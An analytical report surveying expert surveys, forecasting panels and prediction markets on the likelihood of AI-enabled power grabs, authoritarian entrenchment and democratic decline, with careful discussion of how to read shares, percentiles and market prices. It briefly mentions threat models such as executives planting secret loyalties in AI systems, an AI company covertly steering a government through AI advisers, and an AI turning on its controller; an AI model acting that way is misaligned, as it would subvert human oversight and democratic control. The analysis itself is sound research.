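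Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. On a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die, the median respondent chose 2. Clarke and colleagues asked people not to rate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This excluded some careless guesses, but it may also have raised the shares, since people who find a scenario far-fetched are less likely to have spent an hour on it.

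#### Where a human power grab fits

A human power grab falls mainly under "misuse," but that category also covers other risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, gives three examples of misuse: terrorists who invent weapons that destroy the world, a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. Only the last two are AI-enabled power concentration. Clarke and colleagues did not ask respondents to separate them from terrorism, so we can't tell how much of the share for misuse respondents attributed to power concentration.

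Some power grabs would also fall outside "misuse." A ruler's conquest of the world with an AI-run army might belong under "war." If AI companies gradually gained control of the economy and the state without anyone planning it, respondents would probably have put that under "other" or "easily measured goals," since it would not be intentional misuse. A plot in which the executive's own AI turns on him could count as misuse or as an AI takeover. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped in places.

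The survey dates from August 2020, almost five years before the detailed arguments about secret loyalties and automated armies appeared, and its description of misuse referred to a 2016 essay. The shares therefore reflect how seriously specialists took misuse in general, at a time when most published work on AI catastrophe concerned misaligned systems.

#### Why a share needs a total

To turn a share into a probability, one has to multiply it by the chance that the assumed catastrophe happens at all. According to Astral Codex Ten, the same respondents gave a median of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. Using the top of the range for the median share of misuse,

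P(catastrophe through misuse) = 10% × 12.5% = 1.25%

Reporting a 12.5% chance of catastrophic misuse would overstate the figure tenfold, since it is about 1.25%. The chance of catastrophic misuse by dictators and oligarchs alone would be lower still. If they accounted for half of misuse, a share chosen only for illustration, it would be about 0.6%.

The total matters at least as much as the share. The respondents' median total for the next 50 years was about 5%, which halves the result if the share stays the same. Individual estimates of the total ranged from 0.1% to 100%. With a share of 12.5%, that range gives probabilities from about 0.01% to 12.5%, so two respondents who agreed on the share could differ a thousandfold on the probability of a catastrophe from misuse.

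The total also has to cover the same outcomes as the survey's definition, including a future in which humanity survives under permanent misrule. Ord's 1 in 10 is a poor choice because it concerns unaligned AI, which probably leaves out most misuse.

Even with a suitable total, multiplying two medians gives only a rough answer, as averaging each of the 80,000 Hours steps separately did. In that example the product was too low, but here it can be too high, because people who think catastrophe very likely may expect it to come from misaligned AI, while those who think it unlikely may worry mostly about dictators. If one person gives a 50% total and a 4% share for misuse, and another gives a 2% total and a 50% share, their estimates for misuse are 2% and 1%. Multiplying their average total by their average share gives 26% × 27%, or 7%, far more than either estimate.

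A scenario's share of the total risk can also change when its probability does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe through misuse and a 9% chance of catastrophe through all other AI causes. Misuse then has a 10% share. If a breakthrough in alignment persuades her to cut the 9% to 3%, its share rises to 25%, although her estimate for misuse has not changed. This makes it hard to interpret changes in opinion over time. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggested that this might be because respondents had come to see other scenarios as more likely to happen first, rather than because they found the argument for "Superintelligence" less plausible.

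### How concerned AI researchers are about authoritarian control

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Its October 2023 survey produced the forecasts for full automation by 2047 and 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published account by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The response rate was 15%, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

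To keep the survey short, the researchers put some questions only to a random part of the sample. They showed 1,345 people eleven scenarios, one of which was "Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population." For each scenario, respondents said whether it deserved no concern, a little concern, substantial concern or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Authoritarian control was among the five scenarios that the most people rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern:

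| Scenario | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

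In 2023, authoritarian control tied for third with the danger from groups making powerful tools. It is also third in the researchers' chart, which is ordered from most to least extreme concern. Respondents were less concerned about both scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals, even though misaligned AI has received much more attention in the literature on catastrophe.

The 73% is a share of respondents, not a probability. Grace and colleagues point out that someone might call a scenario concerning because it would be especially disastrous, because it is especially likely, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons. A respondent who is certain that dictators will use AI to control people, but expects it to make them only slightly more effective, could choose "substantial concern." So could a respondent who gives permanent AI-enabled tyranny a 2% chance.

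The scenario also describes something milder and more common than a power grab. The rulers are already authoritarian, so nobody has to seize power, and their control does not have to be complete or permanent. A respondent who thinks it is happening now, for example through automated surveillance, would give it a probability of 100%. All the published estimates for a coup or for stable totalitarianism are far lower, but this is not a contradiction because they concern much rarer events.

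Elsewhere in the survey, AI Impacts does ask for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. It worded the question in several ways, and its *FAQ* describes the answers as similar, with medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. None of the wordings mentions dictators. The phrase "the human species" suggests a loss of control by everybody, though a person ruled by a dictator might well feel disempowered.

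#### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts conducted its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. They analyzed 1,580 of these answers after excluding those from people invited by mistake.

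Portfolio gives a single range of 69% to 72% for the three scenarios at the bottom of the table, so concern about authoritarian control fell by one to four percentage points. This is probably not a real change of opinion. If about half of the respondents answered the question, as in 2023, chance differences between the two samples could account for a gap of about four points. Concern about false information and about manipulation of opinion also fell by two or three points, which suggests a slightly different sample or slightly less concern in general, rather than a change specific to authoritarian control.

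Over the same period, the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10% on AI Impacts' most general wording, but concern about the leading scenarios didn't rise. In December 2024, 46% and 43% of respondents thought the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. The researchers may have considered authoritarian control much more likely than the 10% they gave to extinction or disempowerment, but their answers about concern don't establish this, because the scenarios also differ in severity and familiarity.

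AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less in the conferences and journals it recruits from. Staff at these companies would be best placed to know whether an executive could misuse the company's systems, though they might be reluctant to say so. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime.

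The form of the question also affects how much concern people report. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. People rating a list can call every item extremely concerning, but those researchers had to choose one concern and leave out the rest. Concern doesn't always match expected harm either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns but twentieth when they rated its severity.

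### Foreign policy experts on world order in 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organization, ran a survey between 30 April and 16 June 2026 on how AI will change world order by 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses. CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes in other countries, and doesn't present the answers as representative of a wider population. Of the respondents who described themselves, 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65. Thirty-nine percent rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI, and 73% said the same of international relations.

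No respondent to CFR's survey *AI and the Next Global Order* gave a numerical probability. Respondents were asked how likely only one event is, a binding international treaty on frontier AI (the most capable AI of its time), and chose from five answers between "very unlikely" and "very likely." Another item asked whether military AI makes war between great powers more or less likely, but not how likely such a war is. Most of the other items asked respondents to pick the most likely option from a list, rank options, or place their expectations on a scale.

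#### Concentration of frontier AI

CFR asked how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI will be by 2035. Respondents moved a slider between two or three actors at one end and dozens at the other. Brandt and Segal report that 46% expected concentration and 54% expected the technology to spread. Only 10% chose the middle of the scale, between 40 and 60 out of 100. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that those who expect concentration think progress will keep depending on ever larger and more expensive models, while the others expect cheaper methods that many developers can afford.

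The 46% is the share of respondents on one side of the slider, not a 46% chance of concentration. The slider positions aren't probabilities either. Someone who thought there was an even chance of each extreme had no good way to show this, because the middle of the scale stood for a world with a moderate number of developers. On a related question about how coherent international AI governance will be, the mean score was 32 out of 100, but CFR had reversed the scale for its charts. On the slider that respondents saw, zero meant full coherence, and the same answers would average 68.

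The result also varied by age. 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32% of those 65 or older. CFR doesn't explain the gap, and each figure is fairly uncertain because the younger group had only 65 people and the older one 95.

Concentrated AI capabilities could make a power grab easier, especially if one project is far ahead of the rest, but they are not the same as concentrated power. A world with three equal developers could be much safer from a power grab than a world with one, although both would count as concentrated on CFR's scale. More than 60% of respondents thought nationalizing a leading AI lab would concentrate capabilities further. Nationalization could put both the army and the strongest AI under one government's control, but CFR did not ask how likely it was.

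#### AI companies and governments

In the shorter article, 75% of respondents expect nonstate actors to gain leverage relative to states by 2035, and almost 70% expect AI labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors. Neither question was about whether AI companies could capture governments. CFR defined leverage as independent economic, political or military power, and its nonstate actors included charities, armed groups and criminal networks as well as companies. For the second result, respondents chose which of these would gain the most, so they were comparing AI companies with militias and campaign groups, not with governments. Someone could choose AI companies and still expect states to remain far stronger.

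Respondents' top concerns also included democratic backsliding, job losses, and regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials meant to oversee them. Regulatory capture would give AI companies more influence, but it falls well short of a coup, and ordinary industries have done it without AI. Brandt and Segal don't give the percentage who chose each concern.

These "concerns" come from a CFR question about where the gap between AI and slow-moving institutions is "most likely to generate social and/or political instability." The options were democratic backsliding caused by AI surveillance or disinformation, courts that can't deal with harm from AI, regulatory capture by AI firms, job losses that outpace social protection, and "other." Respondents had to pick the most likely source of instability, so the answers are another kind of share, and even a large percentage for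 backsliding would have been compatible with a low probability of it.

The item also came in the third section of the questionnaire, which 119 of the 362 people never reached, so at most 243 could have answered it. It is a poor measure of fear of lasting autocracy. A government with excellent surveillance might face no unrest, so a respondent who expected AI to make dictatorship permanent could reasonably have chosen job losses as the greater source of instability.

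## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel on authoritarianism by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two of the ten, China and Russia, are authoritarian now on the index FRI chose. In mid-2026, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. But assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would rise to four or more.

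Unlike CFR's questions, the panel's question asked for numerical forecasts, and an outside body's classification will resolve it. But most of the ways a country can become authoritarian are not AI-enabled coups.

### The panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. About once a month, participants answer five or six forecasting questions and explain their answers in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

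FRI looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and the staff of leading think tanks. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI developer, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI weights the answers to correct for such differences, and Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting hardly changed the results.

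FRI did not recruit any of the four expert groups for their knowledge of how democracies fail, and weighting the responses can't make up for that missing expertise. The superforecasters' record on geopolitical questions may be more relevant here than an expert's knowledge of machine learning.

Participants have some reason to take care. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, and FRI adds prizes for accuracy. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster 90. The prizes are a weaker incentive on a question about 2040, because nobody can score the answers for 14 years. A forecast that assumes rapid progress can never be scored if progress turns out not to be rapid.

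### The question and the answers

The authoritarianism question was part of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published the main results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). One of the report's headlines refers to the world's "eight largest democracies," but the text lists the eight democracies among the ten largest economies: the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. A list by population would include Indonesia and Brazil but not Canada.

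The index is the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 each year. It classes countries scoring 4 or less as authoritarian, those above 4 and up to 6 as hybrid regimes, those above 6 and up to 8 as flawed democracies, and those above 8 as full democracies. The latest edition, *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), is subtitled "Democracy stabilises after eight years of decline."

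| Group | Forecast for 2040 with nothing supposed | Forecast for 2040 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | About two authoritarian states, as now | About a 25% chance of four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more |
| Median superforecaster | About two authoritarian states, as now | Not in FRI's summary |

The missing superforecaster figure is unfortunate, given superforecasters' record. They might not also say 25%, because they often differ from experts on extreme outcomes. The two groups did give similar answers to other questions in the same survey, and Murphy and colleagues found that they mostly agreed in the first three surveys.

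Forecasters who gave higher counts argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of political outcomes, and that more of the added possibilities would be undemocratic. This second argument is more plausible because the count starts at two authoritarian states out of ten. It can fall by at most two but rise by as many as eight, so greater uncertainty alone makes a large rise more likely.

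The argument about repression better explains how an authoritarian government would stay in power than how a democracy would become authoritarian. An elected leader would first have to get permission to use these tools against opponents, or use them without permission and get away with it. FRI's summary does not include the reasoning of forecasters who gave low counts.

### What the panel means by rapid progress

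Murphy and colleagues give the full text of three scenarios for AI in 2030 that FRI wrote for the first survey. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that drafts emails and writes literature reviews, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days or fewer.

In the rapid scenario, AI systems can match or surpass the best human minds and workers. They can do years of research in days, weeks or months. No freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service worker can outperform them. A single system can write a prize-winning novel, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts, while other systems run the publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive would. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world and do the most dexterous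 factory work without human guidance.

A capability counts only if a system is about as reliable as human professionals and costs no more to run than a professional would earn in the same time. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, since regulation or custom might keep it out of many jobs. For Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute shortened its description of the rapid scenario to AI that can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

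The scenario does not specify whether one company or dozens have such systems, or whether armies and police forces use them. Davidson and colleagues consider both details important for power grabs. Forecasters had to make their own assumptions about them, so two experts who gave the same number may have imagined very different situations.

### How to read the 25%

FRI often asks each forecaster for percentiles of a quantity instead of the probability of an event. A person's 75th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding. Murphy and colleagues explain that when FRI writes that the median expert gives a certain chance, it is reporting the median of the experts' answers at the corresponding percentile. The 25% probably comes from such a calculation, in which case the median of the experts' 75th percentiles was about four countries.

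Suppose five experts give 75th percentiles of two, three, four, four and six. The median is four, so FRI would report a 25% chance of four or more, although the first expert thinks four is very unlikely and the last thinks it quite likely. FRI's summary does not show how much the real experts disagreed. On other questions in the first three surveys, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

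Percentiles are also imprecise when the number of countries is small. An expert who gives a 26% chance of four or more countries and a 10% chance of five or more has a 75th percentile of four, and so does one who gives 40% and 10%. If the experts answered in whole numbers, the 25% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of the chance of four or more.

Another uncertainty is whether FRI will use today's ten largest economies or the ten largest in 2040. If it uses the 2040 list, the count could rise because an authoritarian country grew into the top ten, even if no democracy failed.

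Assuming a fixed list, the two published figures give a rough idea of the risk to each democracy. The expected number of democracies that become authoritarian equals the chance of at least one, plus the chance of at least two, plus the chance of at least three, and so on. The chance of at least one can't be lower than the chance of at least two, so

expected number ≥ 25% + 25% + 5% = 0.55

Divided among eight countries, that is an average risk of at least 6.9% each by 2040. A simple model gives a higher figure. If each of the eight had a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of the others, the results would nearly match the published ones:

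| Authoritarian states among the ten | Median expert, if progress is rapid | Eight independent risks of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Not in FRI's summary | 64% |
| Four or more | About 25% | 25% |
| Five or more | 5% | 6% |

The real risks are unlikely to be equal or independent, and medians from different people don't have to be consistent with each other. Still, the model shows that someone who gives a 25% chance of two more authoritarian states may think that one more is more likely than not. The 25% also can't be used as an estimate of the chance of a takeover in the United States, because most of the risk could lie in India or Italy, and the published results don't divide it by country.

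### What the gap between the forecasts shows

The gap between "no change" and "a 25% chance of two more" may be smaller than it looks, because the first is a median forecast and the second is a pessimistic one. Without considering rapid progress, a forecaster could give a 55% chance that two states will be authoritarian, 20% for three and 25% for four or more. Her median forecast would be two, which is no change, even though she gives a 25% chance of at least two more. Measuring the gap requires the experts' unconditional chance of four or more, which is not in the summary.

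The same survey's question about mass deaths allows a fairer comparison because FRI reported answers for both slow and rapid progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. For authoritarianism, the published comparison is with a forecast that already includes futures of rapid progress, so any difference looks smaller than it would against slow progress alone.

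How much the rapid case adds to the unconditional risk depends on how likely it is. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, which is a forecast of a vote and not strictly a probability. If it were the probability, rapid progress would contribute

23% × 25% = 5.75%

to the unconditional chance of four or more authoritarian states. But 23% is probably too high for the scenario as written. In Wave 8, which FRI ran in April and May 2026, it asked when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it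 happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039. AI that also surpasses the best people at physical work by 2030 should be much less likely than that. At a 5% chance of rapid progress, its contribution would be only 1.25%.

Even a large gap would not prove that AI causes democracies to fail. A forecaster who assumes rapid progress would also infer other things about the world, such as that governments have probably not regulated AI tightly and that great-power rivalry may have pushed them to spend heavily on it. Either condition could make authoritarian rule more likely, independently of AI progress. Caplan's figures for genetic screening have the same problem.

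### What would and would not count

An authoritarian classification in 2040 describes the state of a country at that time, whatever brought it about. These imaginary cases assume that FRI uses a fixed list of countries and looks only at their scores for 2040:

| Event | Does it add to the count? |
|---|---|
| A president uses an AI-run security force to cancel elections in 2035 and is still in power in 2040, when the country scores 3 | Yes |
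| An elected leader slowly takes over the courts and the press without any help from AI, and the country scores 3.9 in 2040 | Yes |
| The same slide stops at 4.5 | No, because the country is a hybrid regime |
| A country falls to 3.5 in 2033, restores free elections in 2037 and scores 6 in 2040 | No |
| A junta seizes power in 2039 and collapses in 2042 | Yes, if the 2040 score is 4 or less |
| A small group uses AI to take over Spain | No, because Spain is not one of the ten |
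| China's leaders use AI to make their rule permanent | No, because China already counts |
| An AI company steers a government through its AI advisers while elections continue | Probably not |

A permanent dictatorship and a short-lived junta count the same, and a slide into authoritarianism that ends before 2040 doesn't count. China matters especially for lasting autocracy because an answer to this question can't reflect Davidson's concern about an executive coup there.

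The threshold is also far below the current scores of most of the eight democracies. A Metaculus forecast, which appears beside Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), put the American score for 2040 at 7.08. A fall from 7.08 to 5 would be a disaster for American democracy but would not change the count.

The starting count also depends on the index. V-Dem, the other main source of such classifications, reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy" in 2021, so a count based on V-Dem could start at three. On recent trends, the Economist Intelligence Unit wrote that democracy had stabilized, while the V-Dem Institute used the title of its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) to ask whether the democratic era was unraveling.

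### Related questions in other surveys

The panel's other published results are less directly related to a seizure of power. Murphy and colleagues' main findings from the first three surveys concern AI's progress, its use in science and its effects on work and daily life. Wave 4 covered AI research and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the valuations of technology companies. A very high valuation would mean that investors expected a company to earn a lot, but the company could still have little power over the government.

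In Wave 9, FRI also asked whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance. Such a restriction could check a company that wanted to misuse its lead, but it could also leave only the company and a few officials with access to the strongest systems, a situation Davidson and colleagues fear.

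Another Wave 9 question has a threshold close to the one in the MIT study. FRI asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. On the supposition that such an event occurs, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, which implies about

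62% × 25% = 15.5%

by that year. The MIT panel gave 18% for catastrophic harm from power centralization alone by 2030, and for deaths its catastrophic level began at a million, not 50. Part of the difference may come from FRI's requirement of a single event, since losses that build up over several years could meet the MIT threshold. But it is hard to see how one kind of catastrophe could be more likely than any AI event that kills 50 people, and the comparison is a reason to treat the MIT percentages as too high.

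FRI's short summaries also call for some caution. After Wave 5, Good Judgment, the company through which FRI recruits its superforecasters, objected to FRI's account of when those forecasters expected AI to beat a forecasting benchmark. It wrote in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report "tells a very different story from the summary."

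## Questions on Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, websites that publish a running probability or estimate for each question. None appears to have a question on the chance of an AI-enabled coup or of stable totalitarianism. The closest is a Metaculus question about how much democracy there will be five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its median answer, 13%, is probably a forecast of no change. Other questions cover ordinary coups, the state of American democracy, and AI companies that become military powers.

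### How each platform arrives at a number

Metaculus users state their probabilities directly. They stake no money and earn scores for accuracy. The site shows the median of their forecasts, which can be far below the mean for an unlikely event. By October 2024, 32 people had answered the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* Their median was 7% and their mean was 14.1%.

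On Manifold, people bet with a play currency called mana by buying and selling shares in an outcome, and the price of a share is the published probability. In a site description shown under the question *Will 40% of world's population or more live in authoritarian regimes*, Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That would be excellent for an election, but a forecast of 5% for an event with a 1% chance is also within four points, even though it is five times too high. Manifold can check its accuracy only on questions that have resolved, and no question about 2040 has resolved yet.

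Polymarket uses real money. According to Polymarket, a token pays $1 if it turns out to be right and nothing if it is wrong. Buying a "Yes" token for 40 cents is therefore worthwhile only for someone who thinks the chance is above 40%, so readers treat the price as a probability of 40%. The price can be imprecise when few people trade. In an example from the Polymarket Guide, the highest bid is 40 cents and the lowest offer is 60 cents, so the midpoint is 50 cents although nobody has agreed to trade at that price.

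### Democracy five years after AGI

The closest Metaculus question is *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?*, which will_aldred (2024) posted in July 2024. By October 2024 it had 31 forecasters and a median of 13.5%, with the middle half of the distribution between 8.1% and 33.7%. In November 2025 it still had only 36 forecasters, and the median was 13%, with a range from 8.2% to 25.3%.

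The title doesn't define the percentage, which is most likely the share of the world's population living in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures, as well as voters, check the government. Metaculus puts that share at 1.047 billion people in 2023, about 13% of the 8.1 billion then alive. Other Metaculus forecasts fit this reading. Users expect about 8.79 billion people to be alive five years after AGI, and 13% of that is 1.14 billion, close to the 1.15 billion forecast for 2032 on a separate question about liberal democracies.

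On this reading, the forecasters expect the share to stay where it is. Many more people live in democracies in the broader sense, so the 13% does not mean that democracy will collapse in most of the places that have it now. Manifold's *Will half of the world's population or more live in democracies* cites the *Economist* index for 2023, which put 45.4% of people in some kind of democracy. As of October 2025, the 29 forecasters on a Metaculus question expected 52.5% in 2040.

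The share of the world's people living in liberal democracies is a poor measure of a power grab because it depends so much on a few large countries. Americans made up about a third of the people in liberal democracies in 2023. If the United States had dropped out of the category, the share would have fallen from 13% to just under 9%, close to the forecasters' lower quartile. If India qualified, the share would rise by almost 18 points, more than enough to offset the loss of American democracy. Permanent rule by China's current leaders would not change the figure, as in the expert panel's count.

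The forecast also assumes that AGI arrives and, as Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) explains for the whole series, that AGI does not cause human extinction. Metaculus users think extinction within five years of AGI is 1% likely, so the second condition makes little difference to their forecast. It would make a large difference for someone with Kokotajlo's views.

Metaculus plans to resolve the question on 1 January 2036, so AGI has to arrive before 2031 for five years to have passed by then. In June 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was February 2033, which would have been too late. By October 2026, the median was 8 November 2030, which would put the five-year mark less than two months before the deadline. If AGI arrives after 2030, Metaculus would have to postpone the question or close it without an answer.

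As of November 2025, nobody had commented on the question, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters considered AI-enabled coups and thought them unlikely, or just copied the current share.

### AI companies, world government and missing questions

In July 2026, Metaculus listed 41 series of questions, none of them about AI-enabled coups or lasting totalitarianism. The series "Five Years After AGI" had 31 questions. Another series, "AI 2027", had 16 questions about a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI begins to automate AI research in 2027. Its questions cover milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight.

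Two questions in Metaculus's "Five Years After AGI" series concern the power of AI companies. The median forecast for *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) fell from 10% in January 2025, with 55 forecasters, to 6% in November 2025, with 59. The forecast probability that a single AI company dominates the world economy was 7% in October 2024, 3% in July 2025, and 6% in November 2025, when the question had 70 forecasters. It is hard to name news that would have cut the risk by more than half and then restored most of it, so the swings may largely reflect who happened to forecast.

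Either event could happen without a seizure of power. A company could own a powerful army of drones and still obey its government, or earn a quarter of the world's income and stay out of politics. An executive could also seize power without a company army, by planting secret loyalties in the state's own robots. The 6% for military power is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance that a company's leaders take over a country.

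The question nearest to Caplan's subject is Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* In December 2024 the median of 145 forecasters was 6%, and the middle half of answers ran from 2% to 16.7%. Either a democratic federation or a dictatorship would count. Multiplying the median by Caplan's 25% probability that a single world state would become lastingly totalitarian gives 1.5%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because Caplan's 25% assumes a single country, and a government over 80% of the world may still face rivals in the remaining fifth. Manifold's related question, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* to become a singleton, is about rule by an AI system, not by a group of people.

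Several questions cover the nationalization of American AI companies, whose likelihood CFR did not ask about:

| Question | Probability | Date of forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: US government controls an AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | October 2025 | 82 |
| The same question | 23% | June 2026 | 111 |
| Manifold: US nationalizes a major AI lab before 2029 | 23% | September 2025 | 9 |
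| Kalshi: US takes operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030 | 43% | 18 April 2026 | Not reported |

The first figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), the second from a later list at Metaculus, and the third from Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*. Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade on events with real money. Octagon AI, a site that tracks Kalshi's prices, reports that the contract fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April and returned to 43% two days later, and that the site found no news to explain the rise. The extra year doesn't account for the 20-point gap between Kalshi and Metaculus.

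Government control of an AI laboratory is at most one step toward a power grab. A state might take over a laboratory to stop a dangerous executive, and a legislature might supervise the laboratory well. The Metaculus question *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* separates "soft" from "hard" nationalization for each company. This would make it more informative, but it had only three forecasters in June 2026.

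### Ordinary coups and the end of American democracy

Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* covers more than 70 countries. In November 2025 the United States stood at 2% and China at 1%. Manifold has a copy with the same rules, Manifold's *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, which had 49 traders in July 2025. The two crowds agreed closely on some countries and not at all on others:

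| Country | Metaculus, November 2025 | Manifold, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 69% | 77% |
| Mali | 68% | 69% |
| Syria | 42% | 85% |
| Thailand | 38% | 38% |
| Russia | 25% | 41% |
| Peru | 15% | 59% |

The rules don't mention AI. They define a coup as the military or another part of the state's power structure overthrowing the existing political authority. A majority of 14 named organizations, including Reuters, Al Jazeera and the Russian agency TASS, must unambiguously report the coup, and outlets from the affected country don't count. These requirements are a sensible precaution in case a junta controls the press.

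The definition excludes much of what Davidson and colleagues fear. A president who uses AI to remove every check on his power has not overthrown the existing authority, because he already holds that authority. An AI company's chief executive is not part of the state's power structure, and if his systems secretly steered the government, Reuters would have nothing to report. For China, the 1% is the chance that someone topples the leadership, not that the leadership entrenches itself.

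The most widely quoted number on American democracy comes from another Metaculus question, *Will The Economist stop classifying the US as a democracy before 2030*. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the question's forecast on 8 October 2025 as a 25% chance that the United States "won't be a democracy by 2030". A score of 6 or below on the magazine's index in any year before 2030 would count, even if the score later recovered and no one used AI. The expert panel's authoritarianism forecast requires a fall to 4 on the same index.

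The forecast had dropped to 17% by 5 March 2026. Part of the fall came from the shorter time remaining. If the risk were the same in every month, losing five of the 51 months would reduce 25% to about 23%, so forecasters must also have become more optimistic.

Prices vary widely in smaller markets on other political disasters. Manifold's *Will elements of the Trump administration attempt a coup* stood at 38% in April 2026, with 15 traders. It covers attempts by January 2029, whether or not they succeed, and an organized illegal effort to displace the authority of Congress or the courts could count. Manifold's *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic* by 2034 stood at 6% in October 2025, with 90 traders. On Polymarket, a coup attempt in China traded at 6 cents in April 2026, with less than $500 traded in a day, according to Orrery's *China coup attempt before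 2027?*.

### What goes wrong when a question runs for years

#### Money tied up for years

Suppose a "Yes" token for a coup within four years costs 5 cents, and a well-informed trader thinks the true chance is 1%. To correct the price she buys 100 "No" tokens for $95. Her expected payout is 99% of $100, or $99, a gain of about 1% a year. In a savings account at 4%, the $95 would grow to

$95 × 1.04⁴ = $111

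so she leaves the price alone. She would gain by betting only if "No" cost less than about 85 cents, which means that "Yes" would first have to rise above 15 cents. As far as this trader is concerned, the market could show anything from 1% to 15%.

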